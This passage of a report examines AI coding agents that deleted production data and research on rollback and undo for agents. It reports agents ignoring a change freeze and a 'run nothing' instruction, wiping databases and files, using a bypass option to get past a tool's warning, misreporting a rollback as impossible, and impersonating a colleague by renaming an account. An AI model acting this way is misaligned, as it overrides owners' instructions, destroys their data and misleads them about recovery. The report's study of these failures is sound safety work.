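Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour grace period and now delays the deletion of a volume's backups. A reply in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms the grace period. Railway also promised to make each token's access clearer, and it encourages customers to connect agents through a newer service with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool.

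The 48-hour grace period would have spared PocketOS nearly all of its trouble, since Crane noticed the deletion within minutes. It would help less if nobody noticed the deletion quickly. If data were deleted on a Friday afternoon, the period would end on Sunday afternoon, so a business that closes at weekends could lose the data before anyone returned to work.

The change also doesn't protect against commands run inside the database. An agent with the database password can delete every table without deleting the volume, so the grace period never starts. A customer who wants protection against this still has to schedule backups. In December 2026, Railway's *Backups* page offered daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies kept for 27 days and monthly copies kept for 89 days. It still listed as a known limitation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

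In the same thread, one customer had added a separate backup program after reading Crane's account, and another asked for tokens with narrower permissions.

### Recoveries that had looked impossible

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was testing an agent from Replit, a platform where people build applications by describing them. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty.

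The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked.

A claim that data is unrecoverable deserves as much checking as a claim that it is safe, because an owner who wrongly believes the data is gone may start retyping it, let a grace period run out, or overwrite the disk space where the old files still are. The Railway employee may have made the same error in April 2026, though with better reason.

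The freeze was an instruction that the agent could disregard, and PocketOS's rule against destructive commands failed in the same way. Crane cites a third example, from December 2025, in which a user told Cursor not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to prevent this.

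Alexey Grigorev, a data scientist who runs the online learning community DataTalks.Club, had a similar scare in early 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how an agent ran a command in Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. The command wiped the AWS infrastructure for the community's course platform, including the database.

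Grigorev was setting up a second website and let it share part of the first one's network to save money. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev calls this the first mistake. According to Fortune (2026), a small error in setting up Grigorev's new laptop also caused Terraform to misidentify which resources were live. The agent, Claude Code, tried to clean up duplicates but deleted the real system.

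AWS had been taking daily snapshots of the database, but they also seemed to be missing from Grigorev's account. According to a summary of the case on BestHub, Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, and AWS's staff found a snapshot that customers couldn't see. Grigorev had the platform running again within 24 hours and confirmed that the table of course answers held its 1,943,200 rows. The support upgrade added about 10% to the cloud bill.

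Grigorev, like Crane, got everything back from a provider's copy that the customer couldn't see. Neither could have restored the data without the provider, so neither deletion meets Waghmare and Sufi's requirement for a restorable action. Even when such a copy exists, it is a poor basis for letting an agent act alone, because the data's owner can't check it beforehand or decide when to use it.

Afterwards Grigorev stopped the agent from writing files and running commands automatically. It now produces only a plan of the changes Terraform would make, which Grigorev reviews and approves. Grigorev also set up several layers of backup.

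### When the agent can reach the copies

In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. Within ten minutes it had wiped all 22 tables, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026).

The agent wiped the live database without issuing an obvious delete command. It used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma needs a "shadow" database for this, a scratch copy that it empties before each comparison, and the agent gave it the address of the live database. Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding its tables from an outdated set of instructions. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, vanished completely because the old instructions didn't mention them.

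The developer recovered most of the content from backups and from data that also existed elsewhere, but had to rebuild the site and re-enter the rest. This was tolerable for a hobby project. For the shop, a partial recovery could restore the product records but not the orders, and the owner would first have to work out what was missing.

Prisma describes another incident, in which an agent asked to change a single field dropped 87 tables. The project's settings pointed to the live database, and the tool didn't check for this. Prisma's error messages made matters worse, because when a warning stopped an automated run, the message included the option to bypass it, and an agent trying to finish its task would use that option. Prisma has since hardened its prompts about resetting a database.

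The largest reported loss of files came in September 2026. A developer analysing historical stock-option data asked Claude Code to refresh a test copy of the project on a Windows computer. The existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote its own to delete the old copy first. According to the developer's explanation in Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, the test copy contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them and deleted what it found in the real project.

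The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 of them belonged to the old copy. The other 48,218 were live files, including part of the project's Git history, which a developer would normally use to restore deleted files. The developer had no current copy anywhere else. The agent promptly told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

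SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable. The story comes from a Reddit post that no longer exists, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. But the mechanism is plausible, and so is the mistake of treating Git as a backup when its only copy is in the folder the agent is working on. Git keeps earlier versions of files in its history, so it protects well against a bad edit but not against a command that also deletes the history.

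Deleted files sometimes survive on the disk for a while. A reply in the forum thread *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive* advises a user to stop writing to the disk immediately and try a recovery program, but warns that the chances are usually low on a solid-state drive. These drives clear deleted blocks in the background to stay fast, and most laptops now have one, so recovery works less often than it used to.

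Two people were luckier because they had a copy that the agent's commands did not affect. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Claude couldn't reach the version history kept by Dropbox, an online storage service, so Baude recovered the files from there.

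In the other case, an agent with permission to delete only temporary Office files removed a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. Its commands bypassed the computer's bin, according to Docker, which sells tools for isolating agents. The owner recovered the photos because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days and that period hadn't ended. Someone who looked at the photos only once a year would probably have lost them.

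An agent can also delete data while trying to correct its own mistake. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it to undo an earlier error, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*.

### The television series that an AI probably did not delete

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere. The production company had supposedly given the agent access to its server. The story spread widely. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, in Tom's Hardware, repeated it and included the broadcaster's denial.

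*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that human error was to blame and no AI was involved. TV4 commissioned the show and may prefer an ordinary explanation, but it has published a finding, whereas Aftonbladet relied on unnamed sources. The case shouldn't count as a deletion by an agent unless better evidence appears.

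It is still useful evidence about backups. TV4's programme director said that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), citing Aftonbladet, reports that hundreds of days of work were lost. Someone who had asked beforehand whether the material was backed up might well have been told yes, even though that was true only of the raw footage.

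### The cases side by side

The table lists the main cases. Where the owner didn't say what protection they had expected, the second column gives what someone in their position would normally rely on.

| Case | Undo assumed | Undo found | Time to recover | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | None, according to the agent | Rollback worked | Unclear | None known |
| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | Daily snapshots | One snapshot that only AWS could see | Within 24 hours | No data, but a higher cloud bill |
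| PocketOS, April 2026 | Backups of the volume | A copy that only Railway could restore | About three days | No data, according to Railway, but a weekend of disruption |
| Supabase website, July 2026 | Backups | Backups and other sources held most of the data | Unclear | Some content, and the work of rebuilding |
| Windows project, September 2026 | Git history | The script had damaged the history too | No recovery reported | Up to 48,218 files |
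| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 (TV4 denies that AI was involved) | Backup of the edit | Backup failed, but the raw footage survived | Months | The original edit |

The assumption was at least partly wrong in every row. It was too pessimistic in the first row and too optimistic in the others about what the owner could restore without help. As far as anyone knows, three of the six owners still got all their data back.

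### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

Undo failed in half of the cases in the table, but that rate doesn't apply to agent deletions in general. People write about a deletion when it frightens or harms them, not when they restore a folder from the bin a minute later.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose agents mistakenly delete important data 1,000 times, and the owners recover it in 950 of those cases. If one in 50 of the successful recoveries becomes public, that makes 19 stories. If half of the 50 failures become public, that makes 25. A reader who collects all 44 stories will find that recovery failed in 57% of them, although it failed in only 5% of all cases.

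*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. The list is good evidence that such accidents happen in many different ways, but collecting cases doesn't show how often they happen, because the list would look much the same whether agents had made a thousand mistaken deletions or ten million.

Some biases run in the opposite direction. A company that permanently loses its customers' data has good reason to keep quiet, so the worst failures may be missing from the public record, as are losses that nobody has noticed. Publicity can also improve the outcome. Crane reached Railway's chief executive on social media within ten minutes, while antjanlaban asked on a support forum and was told the data was gone. The shop's owner would probably be treated more like antjanlaban.

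Nobody can calculate the net effect of these biases, and the true failure rate could be well above or well below the one in five suggested earlier for accidental deletions in general. The cases are more useful for finding weak points. An owner can use them to check whether the agent can reach the backups, whether the grace period covers deletions made through the API, and whether the only good copy belongs to a provider that might take three days to find it. One well-described failure is enough to justify each check, even if such failures are rare.

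Hosting providers could supply the missing rate. For its 48-hour grace period, Railway records each scheduled deletion, who requested it and whether anyone cancelled it. It could count the cancellations and the requests for help that arrived after the period ended to measure how often customers undo a deletion and how often they try too late. If the records also identified deletions made by agents, Railway could check whether agents' mistakes are harder to reverse than people's.

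## Can agents undo their own mistakes?

In most of the deletions above, a person or a hosting provider got the data back. An agent could do this faster, because it already has the tools and a record of its last steps. But Replit's agent was wrong about whether its own rollback would work. Researchers have tested agents' recovery under controlled conditions, where they can count both failures and successes.

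### When the confirmation gets lost

Suppose the shop's agent has to renew a customer's $50 subscription.

1. The agent asks the payment company to charge $50.
2. The company charges the card and sends back a confirmation.
3. The connection drops, and the confirmation never arrives.
4. The agent sees an error and sends the request again.
5. The company charges the card another $50.

Engineers call this a lost acknowledgment. The agent's retry would have been correct if the connection had dropped before the request reached the payment company. The agent often sees the same error in both cases, so thinking harder doesn't help it tell them apart.

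The standard protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request and reuses whenever it repeats that request. The payment company stores the key with the result of the first charge. If a second request arrives with the same key, the company returns the stored result without charging the card again. If the company's server doesn't check for the key, it will process the second request as a new charge.

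### How often agents recover

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 simulated tasks, such as renewing a subscription, wiring money and paging an engineer. It ran each task in pairs from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a lost acknowledgment. Comparing the two runs distinguishes agents that recover badly from agents that couldn't do the task in the first place.

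The main study used two small open models from the Llama family and compared 2,880 pairs of runs, each with one normal run and one with a fault. To count as a success, a run had to finish the task without repeating or omitting any effect. Without a fault, the agents completed 83.5% of the tasks. When the normal run in a pair succeeded, the run with the fault succeeded only 46.7% of the time.

A third of the pairs used naive retry, in which the agent's software repeats a failed call up to three times. This duplicated an effect in 53.3% of trials. Another third attached idempotency keys to every call that changed something, and their results depended almost entirely on the server.

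| What the server does with a repeated request | Tasks | Result when the agent attached keys |
|---|---|---|
| Honours the key | 3 | Recovered every time, no duplicates |
| Blocks or absorbs the repeat for another reason | 3 | No duplicates |
| Carries it out again | 6 | Duplicates in all 400 trials on five tasks, and in 45% of trials on the sixth |

(The agents never completed the sixth task even without a fault.)

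Overall, keys raised recovery from 42.8% to 53.5%, but Sah and colleagues could not establish this advantage statistically. Their confidence interval for the increase was wide, from 0 to 24 percentage points, because they tested only 12 different tasks, though they repeated each many times. Of the 86 extra recoveries, 76 came from the two payment tasks. The other ten came from a database task in which the database itself refused repeated changes, so the keys may have contributed little to those.

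The average is therefore not much use to the shop's owner, who needs to know which of the shop's services honour keys. Retrying a payment is safe if the payment company honours them, but a messaging service that doesn't will probably send a retried message twice.

The remaining pairs used a local log of the agent's changes. They did about as well as naive retry, because the agent can't tell from its own log whether the server carried out the request.

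Newer commercial models did no better without help from the servers. With naive retry, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in 21.1% of the tasks it could otherwise do and GLM-5.2 in 21.9%, about half the rate of the small models. Keys raised their combined rate to 33.2%. When Sah and colleagues changed all 12 servers to honour keys, the two models recovered 97.2% of the time, with no duplicates in 960 trials. Most of the 21 remaining failures occurred before the model had called any tool. The gain from changing the servers is the study's most useful result, because it shows how much of the problem lies outside the model.

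The researchers injected a fault into every second run, so these percentages don't measure how often agents double-charge people in practice. If one request in 10,000 lost its confirmation and agents then duplicated the effect 53.3% of the time, about one request in 19,000 would result in a duplicate. A shop with 480 orders a day would double-charge a customer about once every 39 days.

### When the fault comes halfway through

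Sah and colleagues also tested the two commercial models with the fault at other moments. On four tasks, they could compare faults before, halfway through and after the change. They included a method in which the agent's software checks the server's state before retrying.

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault halfway | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.2% recovered | 0% | 43.1% |
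| Idempotency keys | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

A fault that occurs before an agent changes anything is fairly harmless, because a retry has nothing to duplicate. If the fault occurs partway through a series of changes, idempotency keys don't help, because each key covers only one call and the problem is that the series is unfinished.

Checking the system's state first let the agent recover in only one of the four tasks that were interrupted halfway. In that task, the agent was replacing one version of a service with another. The check showed that the new version was already running, so the agent only had to redirect the traffic. In a Git task, the interrupted command had left behind a lock file that blocked later commands, and the agent's software had no step for removing it. In a storage task, the check couldn't detect the half-finished upload, so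 the agent started another.

Checking first looked even better in a separate test where acknowledgments were lost. The software recovered in every case where the agent could do the task at all. On seven of the 12 tasks, however, it had no way to check, so it didn't retry. This was the right choice only because the researchers had placed every fault after the change had taken effect. If the payment had never reached the company, not retrying would have left the subscription unpaid. An agent that can't find out whether the payment went through should tell the owner so, instead of reporting it as done or failed.

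### Why resetting the agent can repeat a payment

Software that runs agents often saves copies of an agent's context and progress, called checkpoints, so that the agent can resume after a crash. But resuming from a checkpoint can charge a customer twice, and an idempotency key, which is meant to stop a repeated request from being processed again, may not prevent it.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a transfer at a simulated bank, then restored the agent to a checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent repeated the transfer in all ten trials, but in none of ten trials without a restore. The bank checked for duplicates by comparing reference numbers, but the restored agent made up a new one each time, so the bank accepted the repeat as a new transfer.

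An ordinary program would have sent an identical request. A language model writes the request again from scratch, and Zheng and colleagues point out that tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change its output even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The key therefore shouldn't depend on anything the model might reword. In *UndoBench*, ordinary code computed the key from the task, the tool and the details of the call. That is better than letting the model invent a key, but the same refund would still get a different key if the model changed "order 512" to "order no. 512".

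Keys computed from the details can also match when they shouldn't. If the shop owes a customer two separate refunds of $20 and the agent issues both in one task, the server may discard the second as a repeat. The shop could avoid both problems by giving each refund its own number before the agent starts and storing that number where a reset can't erase it.

*Safe to Resume?* explains that saving checkpoints at a different moment doesn't solve the problem. If the agent pays and then crashes before saving a note that it has paid, it resumes without the note and pays again. If it saves the note first and crashes before paying, it resumes as though it had paid and never makes the payment.

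Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 widely used agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Users had reported duplicate emails and repeated charges. The researchers propose ACRFence, which would log irreversible actions. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log and return the recorded result if the request meant the same thing as a logged one. They had not built this when they published the paper, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request.

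### Putting a desktop back as it was

Some agents work through a screen, with a mouse and keyboard, and can't attach a key to a click. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested whether such agents can return a computer to an earlier state after a wrong step. Their method, RETRACE, has four stages:

1. An agent completes a task, and the researchers replay its actions three times. They keep the run only if every replay succeeds.
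2. They return the computer to some point in that run, which becomes the target.
3. A copy of the agent deliberately does something wrong.
4. The agent being tested gets a limited number of steps to continue from there. The researchers then replay the rest of the original actions.

They count the state as restored only if the replay completes the original task and the screen after the agent's last step matches the target almost exactly. The replay can reveal a hidden setting that the agent changed, while the screen comparison can reveal a visible error that didn't affect the task.

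RETRACE is a careful test, though people don't always agree with its results. In a sample of cases where RETRACE and GPT-5.4 disagreed about whether an agent had restored the state, human judges sided with RETRACE only 54% of the time.

Without any instruction to go back, agents seldom did. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the study, restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time on average. A wider test with three sets of cases gave these rates:

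| Model | Limit of 2 steps | Limit of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Oddly, three of the models did worse with more steps. Bang and colleagues take this as a sign that extra steps don't make up for poor recovery, but the drop may instead come from how the test was scored. Nobody had told these agents to stop at the earlier state, so an agent that fixed the error in two steps and spent the next eight continuing its task would have moved past the target and failed. The two-step figures are probably fairer, and even there the best model failed almost three times out of four.

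When the researchers showed the agents a picture of the earlier state and told them to return to it, the success rate rose by 17.9 percentage points on average. The general-purpose models (Claude, GPT and Qwen) gained more than EvoCUA and UI-TARS, which their developers had trained specifically to operate computers. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakened these two models' ability to go back.

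The researchers added a detector that looked for errors, a second model that chose which step to return to, and a recovery agent that tried to get there. These additions had only a small effect on task completion.

| Model | Tasks completed without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

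These figures are averages of two runs, and for some models the two runs differed by more than recovery changed the result. They are too noisy to show that recovery helped the first two models or harmed the others. But a failed recovery could do harm. In one case, an agent was choosing a font when an imperfect restore left a terminal window covering the font menu, and the agent carried on as if the menu were still open.

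Reliable recovery would be useful. When the researchers themselves restored the computer to an earlier point in a failed run, EvoCUA made better use of a few retries than when it started over. Stronger models than those tested are now available, and they may also be better at recovering on their own.

### Noticing that something went wrong

An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location through a company chat. It was logged in as an administrator, and instead of finding Alex, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer, and it never changed the name back.

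Wang and colleagues analysed 95 other failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. The agents did not fully remove the error in any of the 95 runs. They typically made a new plan based on the same false belief as the old one.

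The study is better evidence of how recovery fails than of how often it fails, because its sample contains only failed runs. The result of zero out of 95 therefore leaves out any run in which an agent repaired its error and finished the task. A language model annotated the runs, and the researchers had not yet had people check the annotations.

It also shows the limits of resetting an agent. Returning the agent to the moment before its error would have been enough in 35 of the runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. Almost none of the runs changed anything in an outside system, and such changes would have made recovery harder.

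### Adding undo around the agent

If agents can't be relied on to repair their own mistakes, the software around them can repair some. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. Before it tries a repair, STRATUS records the current state and measures its severity by a weighted total of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. It then runs up to 20 commands and records each change. If the total is higher at the end, or the system has crashed, an undo program reverses the changes one by one, starting with the latest.

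In one example, an agent installs a faulty version of a program and the total rises from 15 to 30. STRATUS reverses the changes and the total returns to 15, so the agent can try something else. The undo program follows the stack mechanically, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement of what went wrong.

STRATUS also blocks actions that can't be undone, or converts them into ones that can. For example, if the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup disk. In the shop, the same rule would have moved "orders-old" instead of deleting it, and the owner could easily have moved it back.

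STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks. Chen, Pan and colleagues credit much of this to the ability to undo a failed attempt and try again. They also prove that a completed attempt never leaves the system worse overall than it was at the start, assuming that undo restores the earlier state exactly. They try to enforce this in the software, but acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when an application keeps its own data or deals with outside systems.

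The total may also rise during an attempt, even if it falls again afterwards, and the shop's customers will notice if they try to pay in the meantime. The total includes only problems that the monitoring detects. Atlassian's monitoring detected no problem while a script deleted 883 customer sites, so a similar deletion could pass this test unless STRATUS classified the command as destructive and blocked it first.

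*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) handles actions with no exact inverse by adapting the saga, an old method that pairs each step with a compensating one. Suppose an agent is arranging the shop owner's trip to a trade fair and has booked a hotel and a train when the flight falls through. SagaLLM keeps a record of which bookings depend on which, uses it to find the ones affected, and cancels them in reverse order. The record is stored outside the model's context, so the hotel booking isn't lost during a long conversation. The shop owner still has to pay any cancellation fee the hotel charges.

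*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a simplified version of this idea on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The mechanism raised average task scores in seven of 18 combinations of model and business and lowered them in the other 11. The two models that scored highest without it scored lower with it in all three businesses. The researchers tested their own adaptation, so the results may not apply to SagaLLM itself, and the scores measured finished tasks, not harm avoided. Still, the results suggest that adding a safety mechanism can make a capable agent less useful.

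Research on rollback mechanisms for agents is still scarce. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, only 27 offered any rollback mechanism, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information. The 435 include benchmarks and background studies that had no reason to offer one, so 27 out of 435 is not the share of agents with a working undo. The 27 also cover three different abilities: correcting the agent's own stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues note that reversing outside effects is even rarer.

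## Can an action's recoverability be judged before it runs?

Software that blocks dangerous actions, as STRATUS does, has to identify them before they run. It can use the tool's name and the arguments the agent fills in, such as a file name or an amount, to label the action and decide whether to run it or refer it to a person.

### Hints from the tools themselves

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard in which a server program offers tools and a client program runs the agent. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post by the standard's maintainers, describes four hints that a server can attach to a tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with outside systems. If a hint is missing, the client should assume the worst. Clients mostly use the hints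 to decide when to show a confirmation prompt.

However, many servers leave out the hints, and some clients don't apply the cautious defaults strictly. A server can also mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* therefore says that clients should never base decisions about tools on hints from untrusted servers, but most clients trust any server the user has installed. The July revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

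Even accurate hints don't indicate whether an action can be undone. A tool that moves files to a bin and one that erases them could both carry the "destructive" hint, although the owner can easily reverse only the move.

### Five classes and their permissions

Waghmare and Sufi designed their Reversibility Classes to record what the hints omit. The examples below come from their registry, which labels 536 tools on 20 servers.

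| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Default permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Viewing changes in Git before committing them | Act |
| Restorable | The three conditions for exact restoration | Making a Git commit | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A known further step with a bounded cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
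| Irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Running a command that changes a database | Never act without a person's authorisation |

The software classifies a call by its least reversible effect. If the shop's agent uses one call to change a price and send customers a newsletter about it, the call is irreversible because sending the newsletter is. The software also treats a call as irreversible when it doesn't recognise the tool.

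A tool call's arguments can lower its class. A file-editing tool changes nothing if the agent asks only for a preview. Waghmare and Sufi tested 58 rules of this kind for 40 tools. They advise rule writers to define a narrow safe form rather than only check that alarming words are absent. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT usually only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

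The operator can also lower an action's class by saving a copy first, unless the action is a disclosure. The operator declares what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it, and the software must confirm that the copy exists before the call runs. In the file tests, the software withheld the edit every time no copy was available. Saving a copy is the most useful part of the scheme because it makes the action recoverable, so nobody has to guess whether it is.

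Earlier events in a session can put an action in a less recoverable class. Once the agent has read data, a session guard treats any call that could send data to an unapproved destination as irreversible.

### How far the labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi translated the tools' own hints into classes for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. These classes matched the registry for 363 tools and differed for 118. Some disagreement was unavoidable, because no combination of hints translates to "compensable".

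Many of the differences between the hints and the registry would not change what the agent may do. The study's rule requires a prompt before any action rated compensable or worse, and under that rule the hints and the registry led to different decisions for 61 tools. The hints would have let 20 of them run without a prompt that the registry ratings would have required, including ten that the hints marked as read-only and the registry rated irreversible. The other 41 would have triggered a prompt under the hints but not under the registry. More than half of those 41 were rated in the registry as having no effect, and they would probably have triggered a prompt because the server gave no hint and the cautious default applied.

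Sufi then reviewed 150 tools with an AI's help and rated 148 of them, leaving out two for which there was too little evidence. The ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools and were higher for 67.

| Registry class | Tools rated | Same | Rated higher | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| Restorable | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Compensable | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Hard to recover | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
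| Irreversible | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The sample deliberately included many tools from the middle classes. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match rate from 51% to about 74%. But most of that agreement is on tools that only read data or whose actions are plainly irreversible, and an owner hardly needs a scheme to classify those. "Restorable" is the only class that lets an agent change something without asking, and Sufi kept just one of its 31 tools there.

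None of these figures measures accuracy. The registry consists of draft labels written with AI help, and the hints are the server developers' own descriptions, so a mismatch doesn't show which is wrong. Sufi was not an independent judge, because he is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after seeing the AI's suggestions. At least one suggestion wrongly rated a browser search tool as having no effect, although the tool can write its results to a file. The software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the researchers derived the expected answers from those same rules. Measuring accuracy would require running each tool, attempting the recovery and comparing the outcome with the label.

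### Do labels reduce interruptions?

A rule that makes an agent ask before every write causes constant interruptions. Labels might reduce them by letting the agent proceed without asking when a change is marked as restorable. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by replaying recorded runs, 1,209 of them harmless. In another 29, where an attacker had successfully planted instructions, they counted how many harmful actions each rule would have stopped.

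| Rule | Prompts in harmless runs | Attack actions that would trigger a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask before every write | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Reversibility Classes with session guard | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |
| The same, with copies saved first | 1,903 | 29 of 29 |

The labels did not reduce interruptions. Across 1,209 runs, the scheme caused nine more interruptions than the plain rule, and both averaged about 1.6 per run. The number of interruptions was the same under both in 1,196 of those runs.

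The likely explanation is that a label avoids a prompt only when the agent makes a restorable change, and these runs contained very few such changes. The two rules produced the same number of prompts in each of the three customer service settings (an airline, a shop and a telephone company), which accounted for 1,112 of the runs. Saving copies beforehand removed one prompt.

The registry points to a similar limit elsewhere. It lists 203 tools that can change something, of which 31 are labeled restorable. If an agent used all 203 equally often, the labels would spare its user about 15% of the prompts. With Sufi's ratings, 30 of those 31 tools would again require a prompt.

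The scheme caught 11 more attack actions than the plain rule, all because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When the researchers treated such visits as ordinary reading, both caught 18, so the scheme's advantage against attacks has little to do with undo.

Labels may still reduce the number of prompts in other settings. For example, a programming agent that edits files with a saved history makes many more restorable changes than a customer-service agent. The replay also left out the advance budget for compensable actions, which might remove many prompts about bookings and refunds. Nobody has tested either possibility with people answering the prompts. According to the Model Context Protocol post, developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and rely on isolating the agent instead.

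### Searching for a way back

POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built, looks for the undo itself. For each business, a person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR uses these entries and the current state of the database to look for a sequence of inverse actions. It scores each step as follows, where *w* is the writer's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1:

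- An exact inverse scores *w*.
- An action that someone can reverse only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds at the moment, and 0 otherwise.
- Compensation scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* represents a lasting cost such as a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses up something irreplaceable or has an outside effect scores 0.

A sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. Suppose the writer is 0.9 confident that cancelling a booking reverses it, apart from the fee, and sets the loss from the fee at 0.1. The step scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81 and passes. With a loss of 0.15, it would score about 0.77, and POLAR would block the booking.

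POLAR's score is not a probability of recovery. If ten steps each had an independent 81% chance of working, all ten would work only 12% of the time, but the sequence would still score 0.81.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service with six models. They attempted 150 runs for each model in each business. The table shows how much POLAR changed the average task score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

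| Business | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemotron 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.11 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Shop | −0.10 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Telephone company | +0.04 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.06 |

Scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The gains were largest for weaker models at the airline, while the two strongest models scored lower there and dropped even more in the shop. GPT-OSS-120B's shop score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked that model's attempts to process a return 150 times, because it counts a return as an outside effect. But an action can be impossible to undo and still be what the customer asked for, so a system that refuses instead of asking will block useful work.

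It is also unclear whether the search for inverses produced the airline gains. One variant accepted only exact inverses, and since the airline's tools had none, it blocked nearly every change. It still raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.087, about as much as the full version's 0.080 in the same set of tests.

The task scores don't show how much harm POLAR prevented. It blocked 1,745 calls, and nobody classified them as harmful or harmless. It also never ran the inverse sequences it found, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

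### A ratio for the whole task

Zhai and colleagues go from single actions to whole tasks. They class actions by the structure of their effects, adding a class for those that change nothing to the reversible, compensable and irreversible ones. They then define a task's reversibility ratio:

*ρ* = (tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse) / (all tools available for the task)

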